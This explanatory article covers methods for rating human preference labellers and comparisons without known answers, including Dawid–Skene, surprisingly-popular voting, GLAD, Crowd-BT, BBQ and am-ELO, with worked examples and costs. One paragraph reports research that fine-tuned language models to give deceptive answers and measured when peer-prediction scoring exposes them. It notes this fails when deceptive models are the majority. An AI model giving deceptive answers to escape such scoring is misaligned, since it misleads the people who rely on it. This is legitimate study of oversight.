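Most projects have several labels per comparison but no money for an answer key, so they score raters against each other. The simplest method treats the majority label as the reference answer. This gives careless raters' votes as much weight as careful raters' votes, even though the labels contain evidence about who is careless.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to use that evidence. Their problem was medical: people who compile a patient's record make errors, and the patient's true answer is often unavailable. The method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer. It starts with a guess at the true answers, usually from the votes. It then estimates every rater's matrix as if the guess were right, uses the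 matrices to make a better guess, and repeats. The formula for the better guess is

P(truth is t, given the labels) ∝ (share of comparisons whose truth is t) × (product over raters of P(rater's label, given t)).

In the following invented case, four raters label five comparisons. A is the response shown first, and Lars always picks it.

| Comparison | Ines | Jon | Kemi | Lars | P(B is better), from votes | After round 1 | After round 2 |
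|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | 0% | 1% | <1% |
| 2 | A | A | B | A | 25% | 4% | <1% |
| 3 | B | B | B | A | 75% | 89% | 97% |
| 4 | B | B | B | A | 75% | 89% | 97% |
| 5 | B | B | A | A | 50% | 67% | 91% |

The vote on comparison 5 is a tie. Round 1 starts by adding up the probabilities that B is better, which total 2.25 across all the comparisons. Ines chose B on comparisons 3, 4 and 5, which account for 2.0 of that total, so her estimated chance of choosing B when B is better is 2.0/2.25, or 0.89. The probabilities that A is better total 2.75, and the same three comparisons account for 1.0 of that, so her estimated chance of choosing B when A is better is 1.0/2.75, or 0.36. Her label for B therefore multiplies the odds that B is better by the ratio of these two chances, which is 2.44 before rounding.

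For comparison 5, the odds that B is better start at 2.25/2.75, or 0.82. Ines's and Jon's labels each multiply them by 2.44, and Kemi's label for A multiplies them by 0.41. Lars picks A whatever the truth is, so his label leaves them unchanged. The final odds are about 2, or a 67% chance that B is better. Round 2 repeats the arithmetic with the new probabilities.

| Rater | Picks B when B is better (round 1, round 2) | Picks A when A is better (round 1, round 2) |
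|---|---|---|
| Ines and Jon | 89%, 98% | 64%, 78% |
| Kemi | 78%, 73% | 55%, 53% |
| Lars | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The method has broken the tie by inferring that Lars's vote carries no information. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It will eventually settle on an answer, but that answer may be wrong.

After a few more rounds, the method would estimate from just five comparisons that Ines and Jon never make mistakes. They look perfect because they always agree, but two people who share a misconception would produce exactly the same table. The method assumes that, given the true answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

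The method also requires most raters to be right more often than not. If we reverse every true answer in the table and swap the rows of every rater's matrix to match, the observed labels are exactly as probable as before, so we can't tell from the data which version is correct. The method reaches the version in which the majority is mostly right because it starts from the majority's votes.

### Reliability scores for preference data

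Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to two preference datasets and trained models on the results. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons and 227 raters, including some domain experts. The other dataset, 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label in every list as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. Scores for the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but if different people filled the same position, its score doesn't describe any individual rater.

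Each label could be A, B or a tie, so the matrices are three by three. A rater's reliability score is their chance of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible correct labels. The mean score on MultiPref was 0.646, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that scores below 0.4 mainly belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons. Glicko would give those people a large RD to reflect the uncertainty, whereas a reliability score alone makes them look incompetent.

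For training, *Rating Raters and Comparisons Together to Route Hard Preference Labels* used the most probable answer as the label, discarded comparisons where that answer was a tie, and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. The baseline used the same training methods but counted every rater's vote equally. The paper tested two small open models and three training methods on both datasets, with three benchmark measures each.

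The new procedure scored higher in 32 of the 36 resulting pairs, and the gain was statistically significant in 15. Ten of the 15 came from SimPO, a training method that had sometimes performed very badly on the noisy labels. With DPO, a common way of training directly on preferences, the new procedure raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref from 43.7% to 46.6% against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Most of that gain seems to depend on the reliability estimates. When Huang and colleagues kept the weighting but went back to equal votes, the win rate was 42.5%, slightly below the baseline.

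Still, it isn't clear that the benefit comes from knowing which raters are reliable. Equal voting turned 12% of MultiPref's comparisons into ties, while Dawid and Skene's method turned 29% into ties. Both procedures discard ties, so the model that used Dawid and Skene's method trained on 19% fewer comparisons. (Huang and colleagues credit cleaner data for a fall in training time, but this model's training time also fell by 19%, which the smaller dataset would explain by itself.) Dropping the most disputed comparisons might have worked as well, without any reliability scores. Huang and colleagues also tested removing labels that raters had marked as unconfident or as random guesses. That helped less, with a win rate of 45.2%, but it removed only 4% of the labels, so it is a weak control.

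Huang and colleagues also write that the scores "account for the difficulty of comparison tasks", so that a rater who labels many ambiguous comparisons isn't unfairly penalised. Their equations don't support this, because the chance of a correct label depends only on the rater and the true answer, with no term for the comparison itself.

In the earlier example, Ruth was a better rater than Omar but did most of the hard comparisons. Even if the method were given every true answer, its estimate of a rater's matrix would reduce to counting matches. If A and B are correct equally often and each rater does equally well on both, Ruth would score 0.725 and Omar 0.77, the same raw accuracies that wrongly ranked Omar above Ruth.

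The method penalises a miss less on an ambiguous comparison, where its estimate of the answer is uncertain, but it also gives less credit for a match. Consider a rater who labels only comparisons where the method gives the likelier response a 60% probability, half of them favouring A and half favouring B. If this rater picks the likelier response every time, the score is 0.6. A rater who does the same on comparisons where that probability is 99% scores 0.99. The scores therefore penalise raters for working on ambiguous comparisons, which is the opposite of what Huang and colleagues claim.

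### When the majority outvotes the expert

Suppose that some comparisons contain a persuasive mistake. On these, ordinary raters are right 40% of the time and an expert is right 90% of the time. The project doesn't know the answers, so it scores each label against the majority of five other ordinary raters. If the raters choose independently, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

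10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.317.

A rater matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong. For the expert the chance is

0.9 × 0.317 + 0.1 × 0.683 = 0.354,

and for an ordinary rater it is

0.4 × 0.317 + 0.6 × 0.683 = 0.537.

So the expert loses about 65% of the time and the ordinary rater about 46%. If both work only on such comparisons, plain Elo will put the expert about 130 points below the ordinary rater. Scoring them against the true answers would put the expert about 450 points above. Hiring more ordinary raters makes this worse, because with a very large panel the majority is always wrong and the expert matches it only 10% of the time.

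The expert's other work can hide the problem. Suppose ordinary raters are right on 80% of normal comparisons and the expert on 95%. The expert then matches the majority of five raters 90% of the time, and an ordinary rater matches it 77% of the time. If both label the same mixture of normal and misleading comparisons, the expert stays ahead overall until about 42% are misleading. A project that uses experts mainly for hard cases could easily exceed that share.

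Dawid and Skene's method helps if the expert has a good record on other comparisons. Suppose 20% of everyone's comparisons are misleading, so that overall accuracy is 94% for the expert and 72% for ordinary raters, and the method has learned these figures. If three of five ordinary raters choose the wrong response and the expert agrees with the other two, the method chooses the expert's answer with 86% confidence. If four choose the wrong response and the expert agrees with the fifth, it narrowly favors the answer of the four. The method is right on about 60% of misleading comparisons, compared with 32% for the majority and 90% for the expert.

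If every comparison is misleading, using the method is worse than not using it. It starts from the votes and estimates that ordinary raters are right 60% of the time and the expert 10%. It then counts the expert's label as strong evidence for the response the expert rejected.

### Looking for a correct minority

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people to predict how others will vote, as well as to vote themselves. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. In one example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly say "yes", because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who say "no" probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect most people to get it wrong. Since both groups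 predict many "yes" votes, "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" gets more, so the method picks "no". Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because the two groups were about equally confident.

This can work because voters have two possible worlds in mind. Suppose 60% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were not, and 90% would if it were. Voters know these rates but not which world they are in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual yes vote is 60%, below almost every prediction.

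In the misleading comparison, 60% of ordinary raters choose the wrong response. Suppose those raters expect 80% of people to agree with them, and the raters who choose correctly expect 70% to choose wrongly. The average prediction for the wrong response is then 76%. In a large group, its actual share would be lower than that, so the method picks the right response. With only five raters, the method picks the right response 66% of the time, compared with 32% for the majority vote. The expert would match these answers 63% of the time and an ordinary rater 47%, so the expert would again rank higher, as it should be.

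Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, pictures of skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The artworks show that majority voting can fail even among specialists. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge once for each person.

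The mathematical guarantee covers a very large group of ideal reasoners choosing between two answers. They must share the same background knowledge, know how people would vote if either answer were correct, and receive their private evidence independently. Real raters may not be able to predict votes. If everyone in the misleading case predicts an even split, the wrong answer's 60% share exceeds the prediction, so the method picks it. Something similar happened when Prelec and colleagues gave trivia questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items, compared with 22% in the other studies, and errors fell by only 14%. This is a bad sign for preference labelling, which often relies on similar workers. The method also assumes that one response is better. If raters merely want different things,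 a minority that is larger than predicted isn't necessarily correct.

Peer prediction uses predictions to judge people as well as answers. Qiu and colleagues offer a version for a layperson who can't follow the subject. The layperson asks Alice and Bob for their answers, and asks each to predict the other's. If Alice predicts Bob's answer correctly and Bob gets hers wrong, Alice is the stronger expert. For example, on the rolling circle problem, someone who answers 4 can guess that others will say 3, while someone who answers 3 has no reason to expect a 4.

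This rule works only if people answer honestly, since Alice could make herself unpredictable by answering at random. Alice and Bob must also start from the same beliefs and reason correctly from what they know. Otherwise, someone can qualify as the expert just by holding an eccentric view. For example, a man who thinks the Earth is flat knows what his neighbour thinks, but the neighbour probably won't guess his view.

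The method that Qiu and colleagues tested removes the need for Alice and Bob to make predictions. A third party, here called the predictor, estimates Bob's answer before and after seeing Alice's. Alice's score is

log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer).

In theory, this scoring gives an expert credit even when the other raters disagree. Suppose that on misleading comparisons the expert is right 90% of the time and ordinary raters 40%, that A and B are correct equally often, and that the predictor knows all this. Before seeing any label, the predictor gives an ordinary rater a 50% chance of choosing A. If the expert chose A, this falls to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%. If another ordinary rater chose A, it rises to 52%. The expert's label shifts the forecast by 8 points and the ordinary rater's by 2. The average score grows roughly with the square of the shift, so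 the expert scores about 16 times as much, despite usually disagreeing with the others. But the scores are so small that it would take about 600 labels to show convincingly that the expert's average is above zero. And a predictor who doesn't know that ordinary raters usually get these comparisons wrong will shift the forecast in the wrong direction after seeing the expert's label.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium if everyone shares the same prior beliefs. If beliefs differ, the result holds approximately when the pool of participants and predictors is large and representative. In their experiments, language models wrote answers of several hundred words, which give a predictor far more information than a choice between two responses. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction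 scores, which restored most of its lost accuracy. The predictor was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the trained model's size.

The scores were much less reliable in some subjects than in others. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The number of deceptive participants also mattered. With four participants and a predictor of 7 billion parameters, honest models scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, honest models still mostly scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

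## Models that fit skill and difficulty to the whole dataset

Elo and Glicko use each label once, in the order it arrives. A project that has stored its labels can instead model each label's probability as a function of the unknown skills and difficulties, then find the values that make the full set of labels most probable. It can also treat the true answers as unknowns, as Dawid and Skene's method does. The models differ mainly in the formula that turns skill and difficulty into a probability, and this formula strongly affects how much an expert appears to help on a hard comparison.

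### What a joint fit gains and costs

A joint fit maximises the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the labels. The order of the labels doesn't change this sum, so it doesn't change the result. In the earlier Glicko example, a comparison's rating ended at 1634 or 1663 depending on which of two labels came first, whereas a joint fit would give the same rating for either order.

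In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain why Elo lacks this property. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to one player's rating is the sum of C × (S − E) over all of that player's games, where C is a constant. Elo's update, K × (S − E), is therefore an uphill step that uses only one label. Because K doesn't shrink, the rating never settles, and recent labels count for more than old ones. Leaderboards that use Elo often work around this by shuffling the labels many times and averaging the resulting ratings.

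A joint fit also describes uncertainty more fully. The more sharply the log-likelihood falls from its peak, the more precisely the labels determine a value. The shape of the log-likelihood around the peak also shows which errors are correlated. If the same three raters labelled two comparisons, overrating those raters makes both comparisons look harder than they are, so we know the difference between the two difficulties better than we know either one. Glicko can't record these correlations because it keeps a single RD for each player.

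But a joint fit can't make up for missing labels. With the guessing floor, three labels from raters evenly matched with a comparison leave a standard error of about 350 Elo points in its estimated difficulty, which is the rating deviation (RD) Glicko gives an unrated player.

New labels require a new fit, although this usually takes little computing time. In *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues fitted their model to labels for a million images in about 10 minutes on one processor core. They suggest starting each new fit from the previous solution to save time.

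Slow response to changes in a rater's skill is a bigger problem. Suppose a rater labels 900 comparisons with 90% accuracy, then clicks at random for the next 100. Their overall accuracy is still 86%, so a joint fit that assumes constant skill will barely lower their estimated skill. After the same 100 labels, an Elo rating with K = 24 would have lost more than nine tenths of the rater's lead. A project can fit only recent labels, but then it has less data.

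### Three formulas for a hard comparison

The additive family subtracts difficulty from skill, as the Rasch model does. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, use a general version:

P(match) = g + (1 − g) × 1/(1 + exp(−k × (skill − difficulty))).

Each comparison has its own g, the chance of guessing right, and its own k, which controls how sharply the comparison separates strong raters from weak ones and is called "discrimination" in test theory. The model can also give each rater a separate skill for each possible true answer, as Dawid and Skene's model does. Han and colleagues recommend a single skill per rater when the options have no natural order, as with two consumer brands. This also applies to two responses shown in random order.

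The multiplicative family began with GLAD, the model that Whitehill and colleagues fitted to the million images:

P(match) = 1/(1 + exp(−skill × ease)).

Ease is always positive, and difficulty is 1/ease. As a comparison gets harder, the product of skill and ease shrinks towards zero and everyone's accuracy approaches 50%, so the formula needs no separate guessing floor. A rater with zero skill is guessing, and one with negative skill tends to pick the wrong response.

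The discrimination family starts from the quality scores of the two responses. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which mixes the Bradley-Terry probability with its opposite:

P(rater chooses A) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A).

The parameter η is 1 for a perfect rater, 0.5 for one who guesses and 0 for one who reliably gets things backwards. *am-ELO* and the judge-aware model described below instead multiply the quality gap by the rater's discrimination β, as in the hybrid formula given earlier. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* goes back to mixing. In its model, called BBQ, a rater makes a real judgement with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin:

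P(rater chooses A) = q × P(A beats B) + (1 − q) × 0.5.

If we set q = 2η − 1, BBQ's formula becomes the Crowd-BT formula. BBQ is therefore Crowd-BT restricted to raters who do no worse than chance, and any other difference in the two models' results must come from the priors and the fitting method.

Mixing and multiplying describe different weaknesses. A rater with η = 0.8 sometimes isn't paying attention, so they pick the worse response 20% of the time even with a large quality gap of 5 points. A rater with β = 0.5 is trying but can't see small differences, so they pick the worse response 8% of the time at that gap, and the rate falls towards zero as the gap widens.

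To compare the families, suppose that an ordinary rater gets a typical comparison right 75% of the time and an expert gets it right 95% of the time. Suppose also that ordinary raters get one hard comparison right only 55% of the time. The table shows the accuracy each model predicts for the expert on the hard comparison when fitted to these three rates.

| Model | Ordinary rater | Expert | Typical comparison | Hard comparison | Expert's accuracy on the hard one |
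|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with a 50% floor | skill 0 | skill 2.20 | difficulty 0 | difficulty 2.20 | 75% |
| GLAD | skill 1.10 | skill 2.94 | ease 1 | ease 0.18 | 63% |
| Gap multiplied by β | β = 1.10 | β = 2.94 | gap 1 | gap 0.18 | 63% |
| Crowd-BT | η = 0.78 | η = 1 | gap 2.94 | gap 0.36 | 59% |

Hiring the expert gains 20 percentage points under the additive model, 8 under GLAD and 4 under Crowd-BT, although all three give the same predictions for everything observed so far. Their predictions differ more for more skilled experts. For a specialist who gets 99% of typical comparisons right, the additive model predicts 92%, GLAD 70% and Crowd-BT 60%.

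GLAD and the discrimination model agree because both multiply a rater's skill by a second factor. GLAD fits that factor, ease, separately for each comparison, whereas the discrimination model uses the gap between the two responses' scores, which it estimates from other comparisons involving those responses or the systems that wrote them. If every response appears in only one comparison, as is typical in reward modelling, the gap is equivalent to ease.

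In the additive model, enough skill overcomes any difficulty. In the discrimination family, as Chen and colleagues point out, even the most skilled rater has only a 50% chance of choosing either option in an exact tie. Under Crowd-BT, a perfect rater would be right at most 60% of the time on the hard comparison above. The additive model therefore suits comparisons that are hard because raters lack knowledge, while the discrimination models suit near ties. A real dataset contains both kinds. When ordinary raters are right 55% of the time, their labels alone aren't enough to tell which kind a comparison is, so experts need to label it too.

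Most of these models handle persuasive mistakes poorly. In the earlier example, ordinary raters were right 40% of the time and an expert 90%. The additive model with a 50% floor can't produce 40%, and GLAD can do so only by giving ordinary raters negative skill on every comparison. A discrimination model will probably label the persuasive response as better and lower the expert's estimated skill. The plain Rasch curve, which was wrong about guessing, fits this case easily, with skill minus difficulty at −0.41 for the ordinary raters and 2.20 for the expert. The separate g for each comparison could in principle handle both cases, since it can be near 0.5 where people guess and near 0 where they are fooled, but a handful of labels is far too few to estimate it.

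### Whether a difficulty term helps

Whitehill and colleagues tested the value of modelling difficulty in a simulation with 1,000 images, half easy and half hard, and 50 labelers. Everyone was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad labelers 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the images wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but majority voting would then have made almost no mistakes. The ratio was presumably the other way round.)

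Dawid and Skene's method does worse because it averages each labeler's accuracy over easy and hard images. A bad labeler's overall accuracy is 77% and a good one's is 97.5%, so the method gives a good labeler's vote about three times as much weight as a bad one's. On the hard images, where the votes differ, it should give the good labeler's vote about 18 times as much weight.

The evidence from real labels is weaker. Twenty workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and two certified experts supplied the reference answers. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photographs and majority voting matched them on 72%, a difference of 10 photographs. Whitehill and colleagues didn't run Dawid and Skene's method on these labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from modelling difficulty and how much from weighting the workers.

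Han and colleagues separated the two effects by fitting 18 versions of their model, with different terms left out, to two datasets. In one, five dentists each judged about 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. In the other, nearly 200 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether one sentence implied the other in about 3,000 pairs. The researchers simulated new labels from each fitted model and checked whether they resembled the real ones.

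For the dentists, Dawid and Skene's method predicted too many split votes. Without a difficulty term, it spreads mistakes evenly over all the X-rays, but real mistakes are concentrated on the hard ones, leaving the votes on easy ones unanimous. Adding difficulty corrected the distribution of votes and improved the score for predicting held-out labels from −8,750 to −8,699 (higher is better).

For the Mechanical Turk workers, adding difficulty to Dawid and Skene's method made the predictions slightly worse (−5,097 against −5,084), and none of the 18 versions reproduced the pattern of votes. Han and colleagues note that these workers were more numerous than the dentists, gave far fewer labels each and included more people who answered carelessly. Preference labelling often has the same features, so the dentist results probably overstate how well these models would work for it.

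### Tests with human raters and model judges

Three recent models from the discrimination family were tested on a larger scale, *am-ELO* and BBQ with human raters and the judge-aware model with language models as judges. All three score the systems being compared, so the gap between any two systems is the same for every prompt. The tests measure whether rating the raters helps, but the models can't identify hard prompts.

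Liu and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena between April and June 2023. They dropped everyone with fewer than 50 votes, which left 4,321 of about 33,000 votes, cast by 42 people comparing 20 models. They then compared ordinary Elo, averaged over 1,000 shuffles, with two joint fits, one that treated all raters alike and one that estimated each rater's discrimination. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one.

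| Method | AUC for predicting votes |
|---|---|
| Elo, averaged over shuffles | 0.749 |
| Joint fit, all raters alike | 0.750 |
| Joint fit with rater discrimination (am-ELO) | 0.758 |

Each figure has a reported spread of about 0.007. Fitting all the votes at once made the ranking stable but hardly changed its accuracy. Rating the raters improved accuracy a little, even though these raters had cast many votes.

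Liu and colleagues also corrupted some raters' votes to test whether am-ELO could detect them. Under most kinds of corruption, its rankings were about 30% as inconsistent as those of the other methods. Nearly all the corrupted raters received negative scores, and detection reached about 90%. However, the test made careless raters easier to catch than they would be in practice, because the "random" corruption replaced every win for one model with a tie or a win for the other, which made these raters systematically wrong. Someone who really guesses would have a true score of zero, and the estimate would land above zero about half the time.

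The BBQ study included a new dataset in which 112 people compared the output of 28 image-compression methods and said which image looked more like the original. Fifty raters had passed tests of their eyesight and displays, and the other 62 had not been tested. To measure stability, the researchers resampled the raters thousands of times and counted how often each ranking method picked the same best item as with the full data.

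| Raters | Bradley-Terry, all raters alike | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| All | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| Unscreened | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |

Rating the raters made little difference when screening had already removed the bad ones, but without screening it made a large difference, at least for the top place. Agreement on the full ranking was nearly the same for all three methods (0.85 to 0.86 for the unscreened raters, where 1 is perfect). These figures measure consistency, so a method could score well and still be wrong. The original image, which was among the items and should have come first, provides some check on accuracy. With the unscreened raters, only BBQ ranked it first.

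BBQ beat Crowd-BT by a wide margin despite using almost the same formula. Its prior on q, with a mean of 0.83, probably helped, because most raters had labelled fewer than 40 comparisons. The software also matters, since the Crowd-BT results came from a Google Research implementation that uses a different fitting method. On the largest dataset, with 105,220 comparisons, that implementation took about 15 minutes per fit, while BBQ took a few seconds.

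*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* also checks BBQ's uncertainty estimates. In simulations with two equally good items, BBQ's 99% intervals wrongly separated them slightly less than 1% of the time, as they should. The simulation doesn't cover the uncertainty in a rater's quality, which a project would need when choosing which raters to trust.

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had 10 language models judge conversations from Chatbot Arena and compared the resulting ranking of 20 systems with one based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.970 when all judges counted equally and 0.9955 when the ranking model estimated each judge's discrimination. Swapping three pairs of neighbours in the human ranking would also give a correlation of 0.9955. Weighting the judges moved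 GPT-4 from third place to first, but the top three scores were 0.728, 0.725 and 0.701, each with a margin of about 0.21, so their order is uncertain.

The paper also reports that weighting narrows confidence intervals, by 5% on these data. But weighting also shrinks the gap between the best and worst systems' scores from 1.93 to 1.31, so the intervals are wider relative to that gap.

In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a model that ignored differences between judges gave 95% intervals that contained the true score less and less often as data accumulated, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate. Every judge was equally likely to see every pair, so with enough data the model would still have ranked the systems correctly, but it got the size of the gaps between them wrong. When some judges mostly see particular pairs, as in a project that assigns work by skill, the ranking can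 be wrong too.

### What the labels leave undetermined

Several sets of skills and difficulties can fit the labels equally well. A model is identifiable if the data determine a single set, and none of these models is identifiable without additional information or assumptions.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every skill and every difficulty in the additive model changes no probability, and neither does adding 5 to every response's score in the discrimination family. Xu and colleagues make the scores sum to zero, while Han and colleagues use a prior that centres the difficulties on zero. A project could also fix the difficulty of one well-studied comparison and measure everything else relative to it.

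When a formula multiplies two unknowns, the size of their units is also arbitrary. In GLAD, doubling every skill and halving every ease leaves their product unchanged. Liu and colleagues make the raters' discriminations sum to 1, and Xu and colleagues make their geometric mean equal to 1. GLAD uses priors centred on 1 for skill and for the logarithm of ease. These choices are harmless within one dataset, but they make a skill of 1.2 in a legal project incomparable with the same score in a medical one unless the projects share some raters or comparisons. Known answers don't fix the units either, unless the difficulty of those comparisons is also known.

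The sign of the solution is a more dangerous ambiguity. As with Dawid and Skene's method, a reversed solution fits the labels equally well. Here, it puts the responses in the opposite order and makes every rater's discrimination negative. Liu and colleagues ran their model five times from random starting points without any constraint, and got one ranking twice and its exact reverse three times. Requiring the discriminations to sum to 1 removed the problem by ruling out the solution in which raters are wrong on balance, but this excludes the correct solution if most raters really are wrong.

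Other models make the same assumption in different ways. Xu and colleagues require every judge's discrimination to be positive, and BBQ can't represent a rater who does worse than chance. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter restrict each rater to doing better than chance overall, but warn against this when some raters are adversarial. GLAD's prior only makes negative skill unlikely, so GLAD can still detect a few people who have misread the instructions and reverse their labels. Whitehill and colleagues found that GLAD gave almost the same accuracy from 50 random starting points, but none of these had negative skills, so they didn't test for the reversed solution.

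In GLAD, a project can settle the sign with evidence by fixing the true answers to some comparisons, so that the fit has to account for the labels on them. This takes very few known answers. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time, and 14 of their 20 labels on these comparisons match the known answers. In the reversed version, raters would be right 30% of the time, so the matches favour the correct version by nearly 900 to 1. Measuring one rater's skill accurately takes many more known answers.

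When most raters are bad, Chen and colleagues suggest starting η at the raters' accuracy on known answers. This is a weaker remedy because it steers the search towards the correct version but leaves the reversed one just as probable.

Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, build their whole method on expert answers. An expert labels a small random sample, and each rater's weight depends on the share p of those answers that they match:

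weight = (2p − 1) × (1 − entropy of p).

Entropy measures unpredictability and is highest, at 1 bit, when p is one half. Someone who matches 9 of 10 answers gets a weight of 0.42, someone who matches 6 gets 0.006, and someone who matches 1 gets −0.42, so the method reverses their labels. In simulations on a chess dataset, the accuracy of majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and GLAD dropped abruptly once there were too many bad raters. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi report that expert answers delayed the drop.

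The expert's sample has to include comparisons with persuasive mistakes. Otherwise ordinary raters will mostly agree with the known answers, and the model will treat their labels as reliable even on the comparisons where they aren't.

Finally, the labels have to connect all the items being compared. Chen and colleagues give an example with four items. A and B have each beaten the other, and so have C and D. A has also beaten C, and B has beaten D, but neither C nor D has beaten A or B. Moving A and B further above C and D always makes these results more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Crowd-BT fixes this by adding an imaginary item that every real item has beaten once and lost to once. This works like a prior and pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

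The same thing happens often in labelling. If three raters who are each right 75% of the time label a comparison, there is a 44% chance that they are all right or all wrong. The plain Rasch model then estimates a difficulty of minus infinity if they are all right and plus infinity if they are all wrong. With the prior that Han and colleagues use for difficulty (mean 0, standard deviation 1), these estimates become about −0.5 and 1.3.

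A prior keeps the estimates finite, but it can't connect groups of raters who have no comparisons in common. Suppose ordinary raters label only easy comparisons, experts label only hard ones, and both groups are right 80% of the time. With the same prior for everyone, the model will assign equal skill to the two groups and equal difficulty to the two sets of comparisons. An answer key doesn't help, because it shows who was right but not how hard the comparisons were. Giving every rater the same known-answer tests can supply both the answers and the overlap. Xu and colleagues check for connections between systems before fitting a model.

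The shared comparisons must also be informative. If a rater has labelled only exact ties, the discrimination models can't estimate their skill, because any value predicts a coin flip. Han, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Treating Crowdsourcing as Examination*, argue for judging workers mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, as a good exam does. In their formula, skill e and difficulty d both run from 0 to 1, and for two options

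P(match) = d/2 + (1 − d) × e^d.

On an easy task with d = 0.1, a worker with e = 0.9 scores 94% and one with e = 0.3 scores 85%. On a very hard task with d = 0.9, they score 54% and 48%. At d = 0.5 they score 72% and 52%, so the same number of labels separates the two workers much more clearly.

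## Choosing which rater gets which comparison

Once a rater and a comparison both have ratings, a project can forecast how likely that rater is to get that comparison right. With forecasts for an ordinary rater and an expert, it can work out whether the expert is worth the money. It should choose the expert when

(expert's chance of a match − ordinary rater's chance) × V > extra cost of the expert,

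where V is how much more a correct label is worth to the project than a wrong one. Few projects know V. One with a fixed number of expert hours can do without it, by sorting comparisons by expected gain per expert hour and working down the list until the hours run out.

### What an expert adds

This example compares an ordinary rater at 1500 with an expert at 1800, using the Elo formula with the guessing floor. The prices are based on CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, which gives rates at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI systems. Generalists who check AI search output get $50 an hour, the average job pays $105, and someone with expertise in psychiatry can earn up to $350. If every rater takes six minutes per comparison, a label costs $5, $10.50 or $35 at these rates. The last two columns show how large V has to be before the expert is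 worth hiring.

| Difficulty | Ordinary rater | Expert | Gain in points | V needed at $105 an hour | V needed at $350 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 88.0% | 97.3% | 9.4 | $59 | $321 |
| 1500 | 75.0% | 92.5% | 17.5 | $32 | $172 |
| 1700 | 62.0% | 82.0% | 20.0 | $28 | $150 |
| 1900 | 54.5% | 68.0% | 13.5 | $41 | $223 |
| 2300 | 50.5% | 52.7% | 2.2 | $254 | $1,384 |

The gain peaks at 1650, halfway between the two raters' ratings. At 1300 the ordinary rater is right nearly nine times in ten, and at 2300 both raters are close to guessing. Sending the hardest tenth of a dataset to experts could therefore use them where they help least. If V is $50, the $105 expert should get comparisons rated between about 1340 and 1960, ordinary raters should get those above and below that range, and the $350 expert should get none.

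These figures come from the additive model, so they overstate what the expert adds on a near tie. The expert's extra cost also grows with reading time. Experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues needed roughly 45 minutes to rank three reports, and at 45 minutes the $105 expert costs $41 more than the generalist instead of $5.50.

A project could also buy more ordinary labels and take the majority. At a difficulty of 1700, where one ordinary rater is right 62% of the time, three independent raters reach

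0.62³ + 3 × 0.62² × 0.38 = 0.68,

and five reach 72%. It takes 15 of them to beat the expert's 82%. Seven generalists cost as much as the $350 expert and reach only 75%, so the expert is the better buy even at that price. On an easy comparison the answer is different. At 1300, five ordinary raters reach 98.6% for $25, which beats the expert's 97.3% for $35.

These majorities assume that raters make their mistakes independently and are right more often than not.

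### Deciding before anyone has labelled

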